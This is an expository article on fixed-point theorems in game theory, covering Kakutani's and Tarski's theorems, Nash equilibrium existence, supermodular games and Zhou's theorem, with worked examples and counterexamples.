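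*Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics* (2016) divides a proof of this type into parts. Continuous functions approximate F, so Brouwer's theorem gives approximate fixed points of F, and compactness then gives an exact one. The last part is not constructive, so the constructive theorem gives only points as close as we like to their images. The two-valued step has no such points, since every x is at least ¼ from its image. *Hartman-Stampacchia theorem, Gale-Nikaido-Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems* (2026) also finds the fixed point as a limit of fixed points of approximating functions, but starts from a theorem about variational inequalities.

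Nachbar (2022) gives a shorter proof in *Fixed Point Theorems*, which surrounds the graph of F with a thin tube and uses Michael's theorem to choose a continuous function inside it. Michael's theorem requires the slices of the tube to be convex. Nachbar states that they are, but this is not always true. If F is an ordinary function whose values trace a sharp V in the plane as x moves along a line, some slices of the tube are V-shaped too. One can repair the proof by taking all weighted averages of the values at nearby points, which is close to what Kakutani did.

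### Nash's proof for finite games

In 1950, Nash proved in about a page that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In a footnote, he thanks David Gale for suggesting that Kakutani's theorem would simplify the proof. The set of mixed-strategy profiles is compact and convex, so only the theorem's conditions on the best-response map B remain to be checked.

Write pᵢ(a) for the probability that player i chooses action a, and p₋ᵢ for the other players' mixed strategies. Player i's expected payoff is

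uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) = Σₐ pᵢ(a) uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ).

When the other players' strategies are fixed, player i's expected payoff is linear in player i's own probabilities. If two mixtures both give the highest possible payoff M, then mixing them with weights t and 1 − t gives tM + (1 − t)M = M, so the set of best replies is convex. For example, if three actions give payoffs of 5, 5 and 2, the best replies are the mixtures (t, 1 − t, 0), which form one side of the triangle of mixed strategies. The set is never empty, since at least one action gives the highest payoff and choosing it with certainty is a best reply. B(p) is the product of the players' sets of best replies, so it is also nonempty and convex.

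To see that the graph is closed, suppose that profiles pⁿ converge to p, that profiles qⁿ converge to q, and that each qⁿ is a best response to pⁿ. For every player i and every mixed strategy r that i could use,

uᵢ(qᵢⁿ, p₋ᵢⁿ) ≥ uᵢ(r, p₋ᵢⁿ).

Expected payoffs are continuous, so the inequality also holds in the limit, and q is a best response to p. Kakutani's theorem now gives a profile that is a best response to itself.

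In matching pennies, player 1 wants the coins to match. Again, p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads. The table gives B(p, q), where "any" means that the probability can take any value from 0 to 1.

| | p below ½ | p = ½ | p above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| q above ½ | (1, 1) | (1, any) | (1, 0) |
| q = ½ | (any, 1) | (any, any) | (any, 0) |
| q below ½ | (0, 1) | (0, any) | (0, 0) |

Each image is a corner of the square, an edge or the whole square, so every image is convex. Only the image in the middle cell contains the point it came from, (½, ½).

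With p on the horizontal axis of the square and q on the vertical, player 1's best replies run along the left edge for q below ½, across the horizontal line at q = ½, and along the right edge for q above ½. Player 2's run along the top edge for p below ½, down the vertical line at p = ½, and along the bottom edge for p above ½. These two lines cross at the centre. Without randomisation, only the ends of each line would remain, and the players' best replies would not meet.

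If player 2 replies to p and player 1 then replies to player 2, the combined map from p to player 1's new strategy drops from 1 to 0 at p = ½, where its value is the whole interval [0, 1]. Nachbar uses the same map to illustrate Kakutani's theorem.

This proof needs a stronger theorem than the 1951 proof with the gain map, but it needs no special construction because it applies the theorem directly to the map that defines equilibrium. Kakutani used a similar map in 1941 to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem. One player chooses x to make a number f(x, y) large, and the other chooses y to make it small. Kakutani's map sends (x, y) to all pairs in which the first choice is best against y and the second is best against x. At a fixed point neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, so the maximum over x of the minimum over y of f(x, y) equals the minimum over y of the maximum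 over x. In modern terms, this is the best-response map of a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash's proof covers any number of players with any payoffs.

Conversely, McLennan and Rabee Tourky derived Kakutani's theorem in 2005 from the existence of equilibria in a special class of two-player games (McLennan 2006, *Fixed Point Theorems*).

### Quasi-concave payoffs

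Kakutani's minimax theorem did not assume that payoffs are linear. It assumed that the choices of x with f(x, y) at or above any given level form a convex set, and likewise the choices of y with f(x, y) at or below any given level. A payoff function is quasi-concave in a player's own strategy if the strategies that give the player at least some payoff α form a convex set, whatever α is. Equivalently, a mixture of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two:

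uᵢ(ts + (1 − t)s′, s₋ᵢ) ≥ min{uᵢ(s, s₋ᵢ), uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ)}.

Here ts + (1 − t)s′ is a strategy between s and s′, such as a price between two prices, and the player does not randomise.

Quasi-concavity makes the set of best responses convex. Let α be the highest payoff the player can get against s₋ᵢ. The best responses are the strategies that give at least α, and these form a convex set by the definition of quasi-concavity. If the payoff rises to a plateau between ¼ and ¾ and then falls, the set of best responses is the interval [¼, ¾]. A payoff with two equally high peaks and a dip between them is not quasi-concave, and its best responses are two separate points.

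Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium in pure strategies if every player's strategy set is a compact convex subset of Euclidean space and each player's payoff is continuous in all strategies and quasi-concave in their own. Continuity makes the best-response sets nonempty and their graph closed, as in Nash's proof. Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* (2015) that Nash's finite games are a special case, since a payoff that is linear in a player's own mixture is also quasi-concave.

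Apart from requiring continuity, the condition doesn't restrict how a player's payoff varies with the others' strategies, so best responses may rise or fall. If a payoff is strictly quasi-concave, a mixture of two different strategies is better than the worse of them, so two different strategies can't both be best. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) quotes a result that the best response is then a continuous function, so Brouwer's theorem is enough. The joint-project game is an example, because each player's payoff is a downward parabola in their own effort.

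Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, published in 1952, also allowed each player's feasible strategies to depend on what the others do. A shopper's budget, for example, depends on prices and wages. The set of feasible strategies must be nonempty and convex and must vary continuously with the others' choices, which means that it is both upper and lower hemicontinuous. (Lower hemicontinuity is the same property as the lower semicontinuity defined above.)

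Upper hemicontinuity of the feasible sets does not by itself guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 may choose any number from 0 to 1 if player 2 chooses ½, but must otherwise choose 0. Player 1 wants the highest number possible, and player 2 wants to choose ½(1 − a₁). If player 1 chooses 0, player 2 chooses ½, and player 1 then switches to 1. If player 1 chooses 1, player 2 chooses 0, and player 1 must return to 0. No equilibrium exists, although the payoffs are continuous and the feasible sets are convex with a closed graph. Player 1's best feasible choice stays at 0 as player 2's choice approaches ½ but jumps to 1 at ½, so the best-response map does not have a closed graph. Lower hemicontinuity rules this out because it requires every option that is feasible at ½ to have feasible options close to it when player 2's choice is near ½. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used the theorem in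 1954 to prove that a competitive economy has prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

### Continuous payoffs and randomisation

Suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 1. Player 1 wants the numbers to be far apart, and player 2 wants them to be close. Player 1's payoff is (a₁ − a₂)², and player 2's is −(a₁ − a₂)². Both payoffs are continuous, but player 1's is not quasi-concave, because it is lowest where the two numbers are equal and rises on both sides. Player 1's best response is 1 if a₂ is below ½, 0 if a₂ is above ½, and either 0 or 1 if a₂ is ½. Player 2's best response is to match player 1's number, so an equilibrium in pure strategies would be a fixed point of player 1's best-response map, which has none.

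The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If player 1 chooses 0 and 1 with probability ½ each, player 2's expected payoff is

−½a₂² − ½(1 − a₂)²,

which is highest at a₂ = ½. Against ½, the choices 0 and 1 both earn player 1 a payoff of ¼, and every number between them earns less, so player 1 has no reason to change either.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists whenever the players' sets of pure strategies are compact and their payoffs are continuous. The sets of pure strategies need not be convex. Each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the set of best replies is convex for the same reason as in a finite game.

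Finitely many numbers can't describe a probability distribution over an interval, so the set of mixed strategies is infinite-dimensional. Kakutani proved his theorem only for Euclidean space. Whether the set is compact also depends on which distributions count as close. If we measured the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, choosing 0.5 for certain and choosing 0.501 for certain would be as far apart as possible, and the set would not be compact. Glicksberg used the weak* topology, in which distributions converge if the average of every continuous function converges. Choosing 0.501 for certain is then close to choosing 0.5 for certain, and the set is compact.

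Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to set-valued maps F on compact convex subsets of locally convex spaces. The proof starts with a small margin and finitely many points of the set, chosen so that every point of the set is within the margin of one of them. The weighted averages of these points form a smaller, finite-dimensional convex set. A new map sends each x in the smaller set to all points of the smaller set that are within the margin of F(x). Its values are nonempty and convex and its graph is closed, so it has a fixed point by Kakutani's original theorem. As the margin shrinks to zero, the fixed points found for each margin accumulate at a fixed point of F. Ky Fan published a proof of the same theorem in the same year, and authors now often name it after all three.

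Glicksberg observed that an equilibrium also exists if players may use only some closed convex subset of their mixed strategies. This helps in studying perfect equilibria, which are robust to small mistakes by the players. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) applies the theorem of Kakutani, Fan and Glicksberg to best responses within restricted sets of strategies, then takes limits to prove that perfect equilibria exist in infinite games.

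Glicksberg's argument requires continuous payoffs, so it does not apply to the pricing game with two firms, where the firm with the lower price gets all the buyers and profits jump when the prices are equal.

### When best responses are not convex

In 1946, Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery generalised Kakutani's theorem to allow some non-convex values, including contractible ones. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to one of its points without leaving the set. Every convex set is contractible, and so are some non-convex sets, such as a plus sign or a crescent. In one dimension the generalisation adds no new values, because every contractible subset of the line is an interval or a point. The two-valued step is still excluded, because two separate points cannot shrink to one without crossing the gap between them.

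Kakutani's theorem fails if the values are only required to be connected instead of convex. Let K be the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and let F(x) be the set of points in K at distance ½ from x. Each F(x) is a circle or an arc of one, so it is connected, and the graph of F is closed. But F has no fixed point, because no point is at distance ½ from itself. The image of the origin is a full circle, which is not contractible because it has a hole.

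Eilenberg and Montgomery also weakened the condition on K. As McLennan presents the theorem, K must be a compact acyclic absolute neighbourhood retract, and the values of F must be acyclic. Acyclicity is a condition from algebraic topology that every contractible set satisfies. An absolute neighbourhood retract is, roughly, a set that is not infinitely complicated near any of its points. Convex sets and polyhedra are examples.

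The local condition cannot be dropped, because in 1953 Shin'ichi Kinoshita found a compact contractible set in three-dimensional space with a continuous function to itself that has no fixed point. This disproved the conjecture that every continuous function from a compact contractible set to itself has one. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) nevertheless states the conjecture as a fact for subsets of Euclidean space. It cites a theorem by Edward Begle that also requires the set to be locally contractible, and claims that every subset of Euclidean space is. The set {0, 1, ½, ⅓, …} is not, because every neighbourhood of 0 contains isolated points, which cannot move continuously to 0. An existence proof that uses Begle's theorem without the local condition therefore has to check that its own strategy sets are locally contractible.

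Contractible values have been useful in games where the sets of best replies are not convex but can be continuously shrunk to a point, including some Bayesian games, in which players have private information. Other authors drop the requirement that the strategy space be contractible. Tesfatsion (1975), in *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium Points and the Lefschetz Fixed Point Theorem*, proved an existence theorem that covers some games with disconnected strategy spaces. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (2025) also uses topological conditions in place of convexity.

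Tesfatsion's method relies on the Lefschetz number, an integer that depends on both the map and the space. If it is not zero, the map has a fixed point. For a continuous function on a set made of several separate closed intervals, the Lefschetz number is the number of intervals that the function sends into themselves, and each of those intervals contains a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. If every interval is a single point, the Lefschetz number equals the number of fixed points, so computing it is no easier than finding them.

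### The cost of allowing ties

Kakutani's theorem allows players to be indifferent between strategies, but any strategy between two best replies must also be a best reply. In a game with pure strategies, the payoffs must ensure this. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) considers players who evaluate an uncertain loss by its risk instead of its average. For games with continuous actions and pure strategies, its existence result requires each player's risk to be quasi-convex in their own strategy, the counterpart for losses of quasi-concave payoffs.

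Randomisation makes the best replies convex only if players care about expected payoffs and not about the act of randomising. Suppose that player 1 in matching pennies finds randomising slightly unpleasant and has the payoff

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) − cp(1 − p),

where c is a small positive number. The last term is zero for p = 0 and p = 1 and lowers the payoff in between. At q = ½, player 1 is now indifferent between heads and tails but likes every mixture less than either. Player 1 therefore always shows heads or tails for certain, player 2 replies with the opposite side, and player 1 then wants to switch. There is no equilibrium, however small c is.

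A game can have an equilibrium even when there are gaps between a player's best replies. In a joint project where moderate effort is wasteful, for example, a player's best replies may be no effort and full effort, with nothing in between. Tarski's theorem can still apply if both players want to work harder when their partner does.

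## Tarski: a monotone map on a complete lattice

Tarski's theorem states that every monotone map f from a complete lattice L to itself has a fixed point, and that its fixed points also form a complete lattice, so f has a least and a greatest fixed point. Bronisław Knaster and Tarski proved a special case in 1927, for the lattice of all subsets of a set, ordered by inclusion. Tarski found the general version in 1939 and lectured on it for several years, but published the full paper only in 1955.

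The proof is short and uses no distances. Let U be the set of points with x ≤ f(x). It is not empty, because it contains the least element of L. Since L is complete, U has a least upper bound u. If x is in U, then x ≤ u, so f(x) ≤ f(u) because f is monotone, and therefore x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). This holds for every x in U, so f(u) is an upper bound of U. The least upper bound can't exceed it, so

u ≤ f(u).

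Applying f to both sides of u ≤ f(u) gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is also in U. Since u is an upper bound of U, f(u) ≤ u, and therefore f(u) = u. Every fixed point belongs to U, so u is the greatest one. The same argument with the order reversed shows that the greatest lower bound of the points with f(x) ≤ x is the least fixed point.

The proof works for the upward step, which equals ¼ below ½ and ¾ from ½ on, even though the map jumps at ½ and U has a gap. Here U consists of the intervals [0, ¼] and [½, ¾], and its least upper bound is ¾, the greater of the two fixed points. The points with f(x) ≤ x make up [¼, ½) and [¾, 1], and their greatest lower bound is ¼, the lesser fixed point.

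To see why the fixed points form a complete lattice, take any set S of them and let s be its least upper bound in L. If x ≥ s, then e = f(e) ≤ f(x) for every e in S, so f(x) is an upper bound of S and therefore f(x) ≥ s. Hence f maps the set {x ∈ L : x ≥ s} into itself. This set is also a complete lattice, so f has a least fixed point in it, which is the least upper bound of S among the fixed points. The same argument with the order reversed gives greatest lower bounds.

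The least fixed point above S may be higher than s. For example, let f be the map on the grid of pairs of numbers from {0, 1, 2} that fixes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and sends the other six to (2, 2). This map is monotone. The join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the grid is (1, 1), which is not fixed, and the least fixed point above both is (2, 2).

### Climbing from the bottom

On a finite lattice, a second proof also shows how to find a fixed point. It starts at the least element, written 0, and applies f repeatedly. Since 0 is below everything, 0 ≤ f(0). Since f is monotone, f(0) ≤ f(f(0)), and so on, so the sequence never goes down. It can't rise forever in a finite set, so two successive terms must be equal, and their common value is a fixed point. It is also the least fixed point. If e is any fixed point, then 0 ≤ e, so f(0) ≤ f(e) = e, and by induction every term of the sequence is at most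 e.

If d players each choose from {0, 1, …, k}, every step up from the least element raises at least one player's action by at least 1 until the sequence reaches a fixed point, so it takes at most dk steps. Starting from the greatest element gives a descending sequence that ends at the greatest fixed point.

Whether repeated best responses reach an equilibrium can depend on the starting point. *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) gives an example in which two members of a team choose efforts from 0 to 1. The team's output is the smaller effort, and each unit of a player's effort lowers that player's payoff by c, with c between 0 and 1. Each player's best response is to match the other, so the best-response map swaps the two efforts. This map is monotone, and it fixes every pair of equal efforts. But if the players start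 at (0, 1), they move to (1, 0), then back to (0, 1), and never reach an equilibrium. Iterations from the bottom and top of the lattice still end at the least and greatest equilibria, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

On an infinite lattice, the climb may not end after any finite number of steps, and even its limit may not be a fixed point. Define f on [0,1] by

f(x) = x/2 + ¼ for x < ½, and f(x) = x/2 + ½ for x ≥ ½.

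This map is monotone. Iterating it from 0 gives ¼, ⅜, 7/16 and so on, which converge to ½. But f(½) = ¾, so ½ is not a fixed point and the iteration has to restart there. It then gives ¾, ⅞, 15/16 and so on, which converge to 1, the only fixed point.

Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, prove Tarski's theorem by continuing in this way through the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. After each infinite run of steps, they take the least upper bound of all the terms so far and then apply f again. The sequence must eventually stop rising, because otherwise it would have more distinct terms than L has elements. Echenique (2003), in *A Short and Constructive Proof of Tarski's Fixed-Point Theorem*, shortens the argument to a proof that he says "fits in a napkin".

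An ordinary infinite sequence of iterates is enough to reach the fixed point if f preserves the least upper bounds of increasing sequences, so that f(lim xₙ) = lim f(xₙ) whenever the xₙ increase. The example violates this condition at ½, because f(x) approaches ½ as x increases to ½, but f(½) = ¾. In Tarski's setting, the fixed point exists even without continuity, which helps only in finding it by ordinary iteration.

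### The two hypotheses and Davis's converse

The map that swaps the two points of {0,1} has no fixed point. The set is a complete lattice, but the map is not monotone because it reverses the order of 0 and 1. In the proof, U contains only 0, so u = 0 and u ≤ f(u) holds. The next step, applying f to both sides to get f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), fails because it would require 1 ≤ 0.

The map f(x) = (x + 1)/2 on [0,1) is monotone, but it has no fixed point because it moves every point halfway to 1. Its domain has no greatest element, so it isn't a complete lattice. The set U of points with x ≤ f(x) is all of [0,1), which has no least upper bound in [0,1).

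Adding either 1 or 2 to [0,1) would make the lattice complete and give the map (x + 1)/2 a fixed point. Oyama (2023), in *Lattices and Supermodularity*, gives [0,1) ∪ {2} as an example of a complete lattice, because the least upper bound of [0,1) in this set is 2. Any monotone extension of the map must send 2 to an upper bound of [½, 1), and 2 is the only one in the set. The set is neither closed nor convex, so neither Brouwer's theorem nor Kakutani's applies.

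Tarski asked whether completeness is necessary as well as sufficient. Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved that it is: if every monotone map from a lattice to itself has a fixed point, the lattice is complete. The proof starts with an incomplete lattice and finds a gap in it. More precisely, there are a strictly increasing sequence of elements b and a strictly decreasing sequence of elements c, such that every b is below every c and no element of the lattice lies above all the b's and below all the c's. (The sequences may have to be transfinite, and one of them may be empty.)

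Davis then defines a map that pushes every element towards the gap. If x is below all the c's, it can't be above all the b's, so the map sends it to the first b that is not below or equal to x. Otherwise, the map sends x to the first c that is not above or equal to x. The map has no fixed point, and Davis checks that it is monotone.

The rational numbers from 0 to 1 have such a gap at the square root of ½, about 0.70711, which is not in the set. We can choose 0.7, 0.707, 0.7071 and so on as the b's, which approach the gap from below, and 0.8, 0.71, 0.708 and so on as the c's, which approach it from above. The map sends 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.707, 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.71.

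This result parallels Klee's converse to Brouwer's theorem, with completeness in place of compactness. Both results are about all the maps on a set, so a particular monotone map on an incomplete lattice can still have a fixed point. For countable lattices, Davis needed only the maps that preserve the join ∨, meaning that f(x ∨ y) = f(x) ∨ f(y), but left open whether these maps are enough for every lattice.

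### From payoffs to monotone responses

Applying Tarski's theorem to a game requires best responses that rise with the other players' strategies. Two conditions on payoffs guarantee this, and Topkis built the theory of supermodular games on them in 1979. The first is increasing differences. If a′ ≥ a are two strategies of one player, and b′ ≥ b are two profiles of the others' strategies, then

u(a′, b) − u(a, b) ≤ u(a′, b′) − u(a, b′).

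In other words, the gain from raising one's own strategy is at least as large when the others choose higher strategies.

The second condition matters only if a player's strategy has several parts, such as a price and an advertising budget. The payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy if, for any two strategies x and y,

u(x, b) + u(y, b) ≤ u(x ∨ y, b) + u(x ∧ y, b),

where x ∧ y is the meet. Suppose that x is a high price with little advertising and y is a low price with a lot of advertising. The condition then means that raising the price is at least as profitable with a lot of advertising as with little. If a strategy is a single number, the condition always holds, because the join and meet of two numbers are the same two numbers.

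For smooth payoffs, both conditions reduce to the signs of second derivatives. The second derivative of u must be zero or more when taken with respect to two different parts of the player's own strategy, and also when taken with respect to one part of the player's own strategy and one part of another player's. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) point out in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that the theorem does not restrict the second derivative with respect to a single part. The payoff can therefore be concave, convex, or neither in a player's own action.

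To see that best responses rise, let x be a best response to b and let y be a best response to a higher profile b′. Then

0 ≤ u(x, b) − u(x ∧ y, b) ≤ u(x ∨ y, b) − u(y, b) ≤ u(x ∨ y, b′) − u(y, b′) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to b, the second by supermodularity, the third by increasing differences, and the last because y is a best response to b′. Every difference is therefore zero, so x ∧ y is also a best response to b, and x ∨ y to b′.

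This relation between two sets of best responses is the strong set order. A set D is above a set C if, for every c in C and d in D, the join c ∨ d is in D and the meet c ∧ d is in C. For example, {0,2} is above {0} and below {2}. But {0,2} is not below {1}, because the join of 2 and 1 is 2, which is not in {1}.

If every set of best responses has a greatest element, the strong set order implies that this element rises with b. Let B̄(a) be the profile of all the players' greatest best responses to a. B̄ is a monotone function on the lattice of strategy profiles, so by Tarski's theorem it has a greatest fixed point, which is an equilibrium. Every other equilibrium lies below it, because in any equilibrium a each player's strategy is at most that player's greatest best response, so a ≤ B̄(a) and a belongs to the set U in Tarski's proof. The least best responses give the least equilibrium in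 the same way.

These arguments assume that best responses exist, which order alone does not ensure. In a finite game, they always do. For infinite strategy sets, Topkis assumed continuous payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts use a weaker condition on how a player's payoff varies with their own strategy. Roughly, as the strategy rises or falls towards a limit, the payoff must not drop suddenly at that limit. The pricing game with two firms violates this condition, because a firm's profit drops suddenly when its price reaches its rival's. So a supermodular game with infinite strategy sets still needs some continuity in the payoffs, even though the best responses may jump.

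The joint-project game is supermodular, because the cross-partial derivative of the payoff aᵢ(c + aⱼ) − aᵢ² with respect to the two efforts is 1. If efforts range from 0 to some limit above c, both Brouwer's theorem and Tarski's apply. If both players start at zero effort and repeatedly best-respond to each other's last choice, they choose c/2, then ¾c, then ⅞c, and approach the equilibrium at c.

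Oyama shows that if payoffs are continuous on compact sets in Euclidean space, players who start at the lowest profile and repeatedly choose their least best responses converge to the least equilibrium in one ordinary sequence, even if those responses jump. This result depends on pairing the lowest starting point with the least best responses. Olszewski constructs a supermodular game in which the players start at the bottom but always choose their greatest best response. Each can choose 0, ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, then 1, 1½, 1⅔ and so on, and finally 2 or 3. Output is again the smaller of the two choices, but some increases are free, and below 2 the free ones alternate between the players. The players move up in turn and approach (1, 1), where player 2 has another free increase. They then approach (2, 2), where the increase to 3 is free for both, so the sequence has to pass two limits before it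 stops at (3, 3).

### Ordinal conditions

A player's best response depends only on how the strategies rank, not on how much better one is than another. Increasing differences is a condition on the sizes of gains. In 1994, Milgrom and Shannon replaced it with the single-crossing property, which is a condition only on the signs of gains. If a higher strategy a′ is at least as good as a against b, it must also be at least as good against any higher b′, and if it is strictly better against b, it must be strictly better against b′.

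For example, suppose a player gains 5 by working instead of resting if the partner rests, and 2 if the partner works. The gain falls as the partner's effort rises, so increasing differences fails. But working is better in both cases, so the single-crossing property holds, and the best response never falls. Milgrom and Shannon weakened supermodularity in the same way. Their condition, quasi-supermodularity, requires that if x is at least as good as x ∧ y, then x ∨ y is at least as good as y, and likewise for strict preference.

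One way to use the ordinal approach is to rescale the payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts mention a model by Jennifer Reinganum in which firms race to patent an invention. The game is not supermodular, but it becomes so if we replace the payoffs with their logarithms, which leaves the best responses in pure strategies unchanged. Milgrom and Roberts use the same method for firms that sell differentiated products and compete on price. There it works if the elasticity of each firm's demand falls as its competitors' prices rise, which is true of several standard demand functions, including linear and logit demand.

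The ordinal conditions are harder to work with. *Strategic complementarity in games* notes that they cannot be characterised by derivatives and may fail when we add payoffs. Suppose the player in the last example takes on a second task, for which working changes the payoff by −4 if the partner rests and by −3 if the partner works. The single-crossing property holds for this task too, since working on it is never worthwhile. But if the player has to work on both tasks or neither, the total gain from working is 1 when the partner rests and −1 when the partner works, so the best response falls.

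### An effort game with a gap

Two partners each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2. A player who chooses a against a partner's b has the payoff

u(a, b) = ab − 2a + a²/2.

| Own effort | Partner chooses 0 | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1½ | −½ | ½ |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The best response is 0 if the partner chooses 0, either 0 or 2 if the partner chooses 1, and 2 if the partner chooses 2. Moderate effort is never best. The only pure-strategy equilibria are (0, 0) and (2, 2). At (1, 1), each player earns −½ but could earn 0 by switching to 0 or 2.

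Now let the players choose any effort from 0 to 2. The second derivative of the payoff with respect to a player's own effort a is 1, so the payoff is convex in a and is always highest at an endpoint. Effort 0 earns 0 and effort 2 earns 2b − 2. The best response is 0 if b < 1, either 0 or 2 if b = 1, and 2 if b > 1. The equilibria are again (0, 0) and (2, 2).

Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the best-response map in either version. With three efforts, the strategy set itself is not convex. With a whole interval, the strategy set is compact and convex, the best responses exist and their graph is closed, but the set {0,2} at b = 1 is not convex. The generalisation by Eilenberg and Montgomery excludes this set too. Nor does Brouwer's theorem apply, because any function that picks one best response has to jump at b = 1. (It does apply to the part of the game in which both efforts are at most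 ½, where the best response is always 0, but to choose that part we must already know where an equilibrium is.)

If we replace {0,2} by the whole interval [0,2] at b = 1, Kakutani's theorem applies, but the fixed point it guarantees may not be an equilibrium in pure strategies. The new map has three fixed points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and (1, 1) corresponds to an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses 0 and 2 with probability ½. The partner's average effort is then 1, which leaves a player indifferent between 0 and 2.

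Tarski's theorem applies to both versions for the same reason. Raising effort from a to a′ changes the payoff by

(a′ − a)(b − 2 + (a + a′)/2),

which increases with b. Both {0,1,2} and [0,2] are complete lattices, as are the sets of pairs of efforts. The greatest best response is 0 for b < 1 and 2 for b ≥ 1. This is an upward step, and its greatest fixed point gives the equilibrium (2, 2). The least best response is 0 up to and including b = 1 and 2 above it, and its least fixed point gives (0, 0).

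In this game, both equilibria are at the ends of the lattice, so iteration from either end stops at once. If one player starts at 0 and the other at 2, they swap efforts forever, as in Olszewski's team game.

### Set-valued maps and Zhou's theorem

The effort game needed no special theorem for set-valued maps because choosing the greatest or least best response was enough. In Kakutani's setting, by contrast, there may be no continuous selection. If the values of a map rise in the strong set order and each has a greatest element, these greatest elements form a monotone selection, so Tarski's theorem gives a fixed point.

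But a selection doesn't describe all the fixed points. Lin Zhou proved in 1994 that they form a nonempty complete lattice if three conditions hold. The domain L must be a complete lattice. The map F must be ascending, meaning that F(x′) is above F(x) in the strong set order whenever x′ ≥ x. Each value of F must be a nonempty subcomplete sublattice of L, meaning that it contains the least upper bound and greatest lower bound, computed in L, of each of its nonempty subsets. The set {0,2} satisfies the last condition in both versions of the effort game, despite the gap between 0 and 2.

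Echenique gives a short proof. Let f(x) be the greatest lower bound of F(x). This point belongs to F(x) and rises with x, so f has a least fixed point, which is also the least fixed point of F. To find the least upper bound of a set S of fixed points, we restrict the map to the part of L above S, as in Tarski's proof, and keep only the points of each F(x) that lie there. Some points always remain. If x is above S, each fixed point e in S belongs to F(e), so by the strong set order F(x) contains a point above e. The least upper bound of all these points also belongs to F(x), and it lies above S.

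Zhou used this theorem to prove that the equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice, but the proof contained a mistake. Yu (2024), in *Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games*, traces the mistake to two false claims about the interval topology, whose basic closed sets each consist of all elements above a given element or all elements below one. Zhou claimed that every compact subset of a complete lattice is closed in this topology, and that a sublattice is closed if and only if it is subcomplete.

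Yu's counterexample to both claims is a lattice with infinitely many incomparable elements, plus one element below them all and one above them all. Removing one of the incomparable elements leaves a subcomplete set, since any two of the remaining incomparable elements have the same join and meet as before. This set is also compact, but it is not closed, because the only closed sets in this topology are the finite ones and the whole lattice.

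The mistake does not affect Zhou's fixed-point theorem, and his result about games is also true. He knew that the sets of best responses are compact, but to apply the theorem he needed to show that they are subcomplete. Yu proves directly that a sublattice is subcomplete if and only if it is compact in the interval topology. Topkis had stated this result without a published proof. In a finite game, no topology is needed, and the equilibria of every finite supermodular game form a nonempty lattice. Yu had not found this basic statement in the literature.

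A second paper, *Generalization of Zhou Fixed Point Theorem* (Yu, 2024), weakens the condition on the values, requiring only that each be a complete lattice in its own right. Its least upper bounds may differ from those in L. In one of Yu's examples on [0,3], the value at x = 1 is [0,1) together with 3/2. The least upper bound of [0,1) is 3/2 within this set but 1 in [0,3], so the set is complete but not subcomplete. Yu's theorem therefore covers the example, while Zhou's doesn't. The fixed points are 0, 3/2 and 3.

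Other work weakens the strong set order. If a player's best responses change from {0,2} to {1,3} as the partner's effort rises, they seem to have gone up. The strong set order nevertheless does not rank the two sets, because the join of 2 and 1 is 2, which is not in {1,3}. The weak set order requires only that every point of the lower set has some point of the higher set above it, and every point of the higher set has some point of the lower set below it. As *Strategic complementarity in games* reports, Che and colleagues proved in 2021 that equilibria exist in a broader class of games in which best responses rise in this weaker sense.

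### The case for order and its price

According to Milgrom and Roberts, Topkis showed that supermodular games with continuous payoffs have pure-strategy equilibria, including a largest and a smallest, and gave an algorithm for finding these two. He assumed that each player's strategies form a compact interval in Euclidean space, but his argument does not depend on the shape of the strategy set. Milgrom and Roberts write that supermodularity "entails no assumptions of convexity or even connectedness of the domain". In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Orestis Vravosinos write that the theory benefits economists by showing that equilibria exist "without requiring quasiconcavity of payoffs or smoothness assumptions". It also covers indivisible choices, such as the number of factories to build, and strategies that are functions.

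Economists have found many games of this kind. Joining a communication network often becomes more valuable as others join. Withdrawing money from a bank becomes more attractive as other depositors withdraw theirs. In some models of price competition between firms with differentiated products, a firm gains more from raising its price when its competitors raise theirs. Milgrom and Roberts also used the theory to compare equilibria with other predictions of how people will play and to study the effects of changing a parameter.

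In return, every player's best response must move in the same direction as the strategies it answers. If even one player responds in the opposite direction, the game may have no pure-strategy equilibrium. Suppose player 1's payoff in the effort game becomes −a₁a₂ + a₁²/2, while player 2's stays the same. Player 1's best response is now 2 if player 2's effort is below 1, and 0 if it is above 1. If both start at 0, player 1 switches to 2, player 2 follows, player 1 goes back to 0, and player 2 follows again. Best responses are always 0 or 2 for both players, and this cycle passes through all four combinations, so none of them is an equilibrium. This is true whether the players choose from {0,1,2} or from the whole interval.

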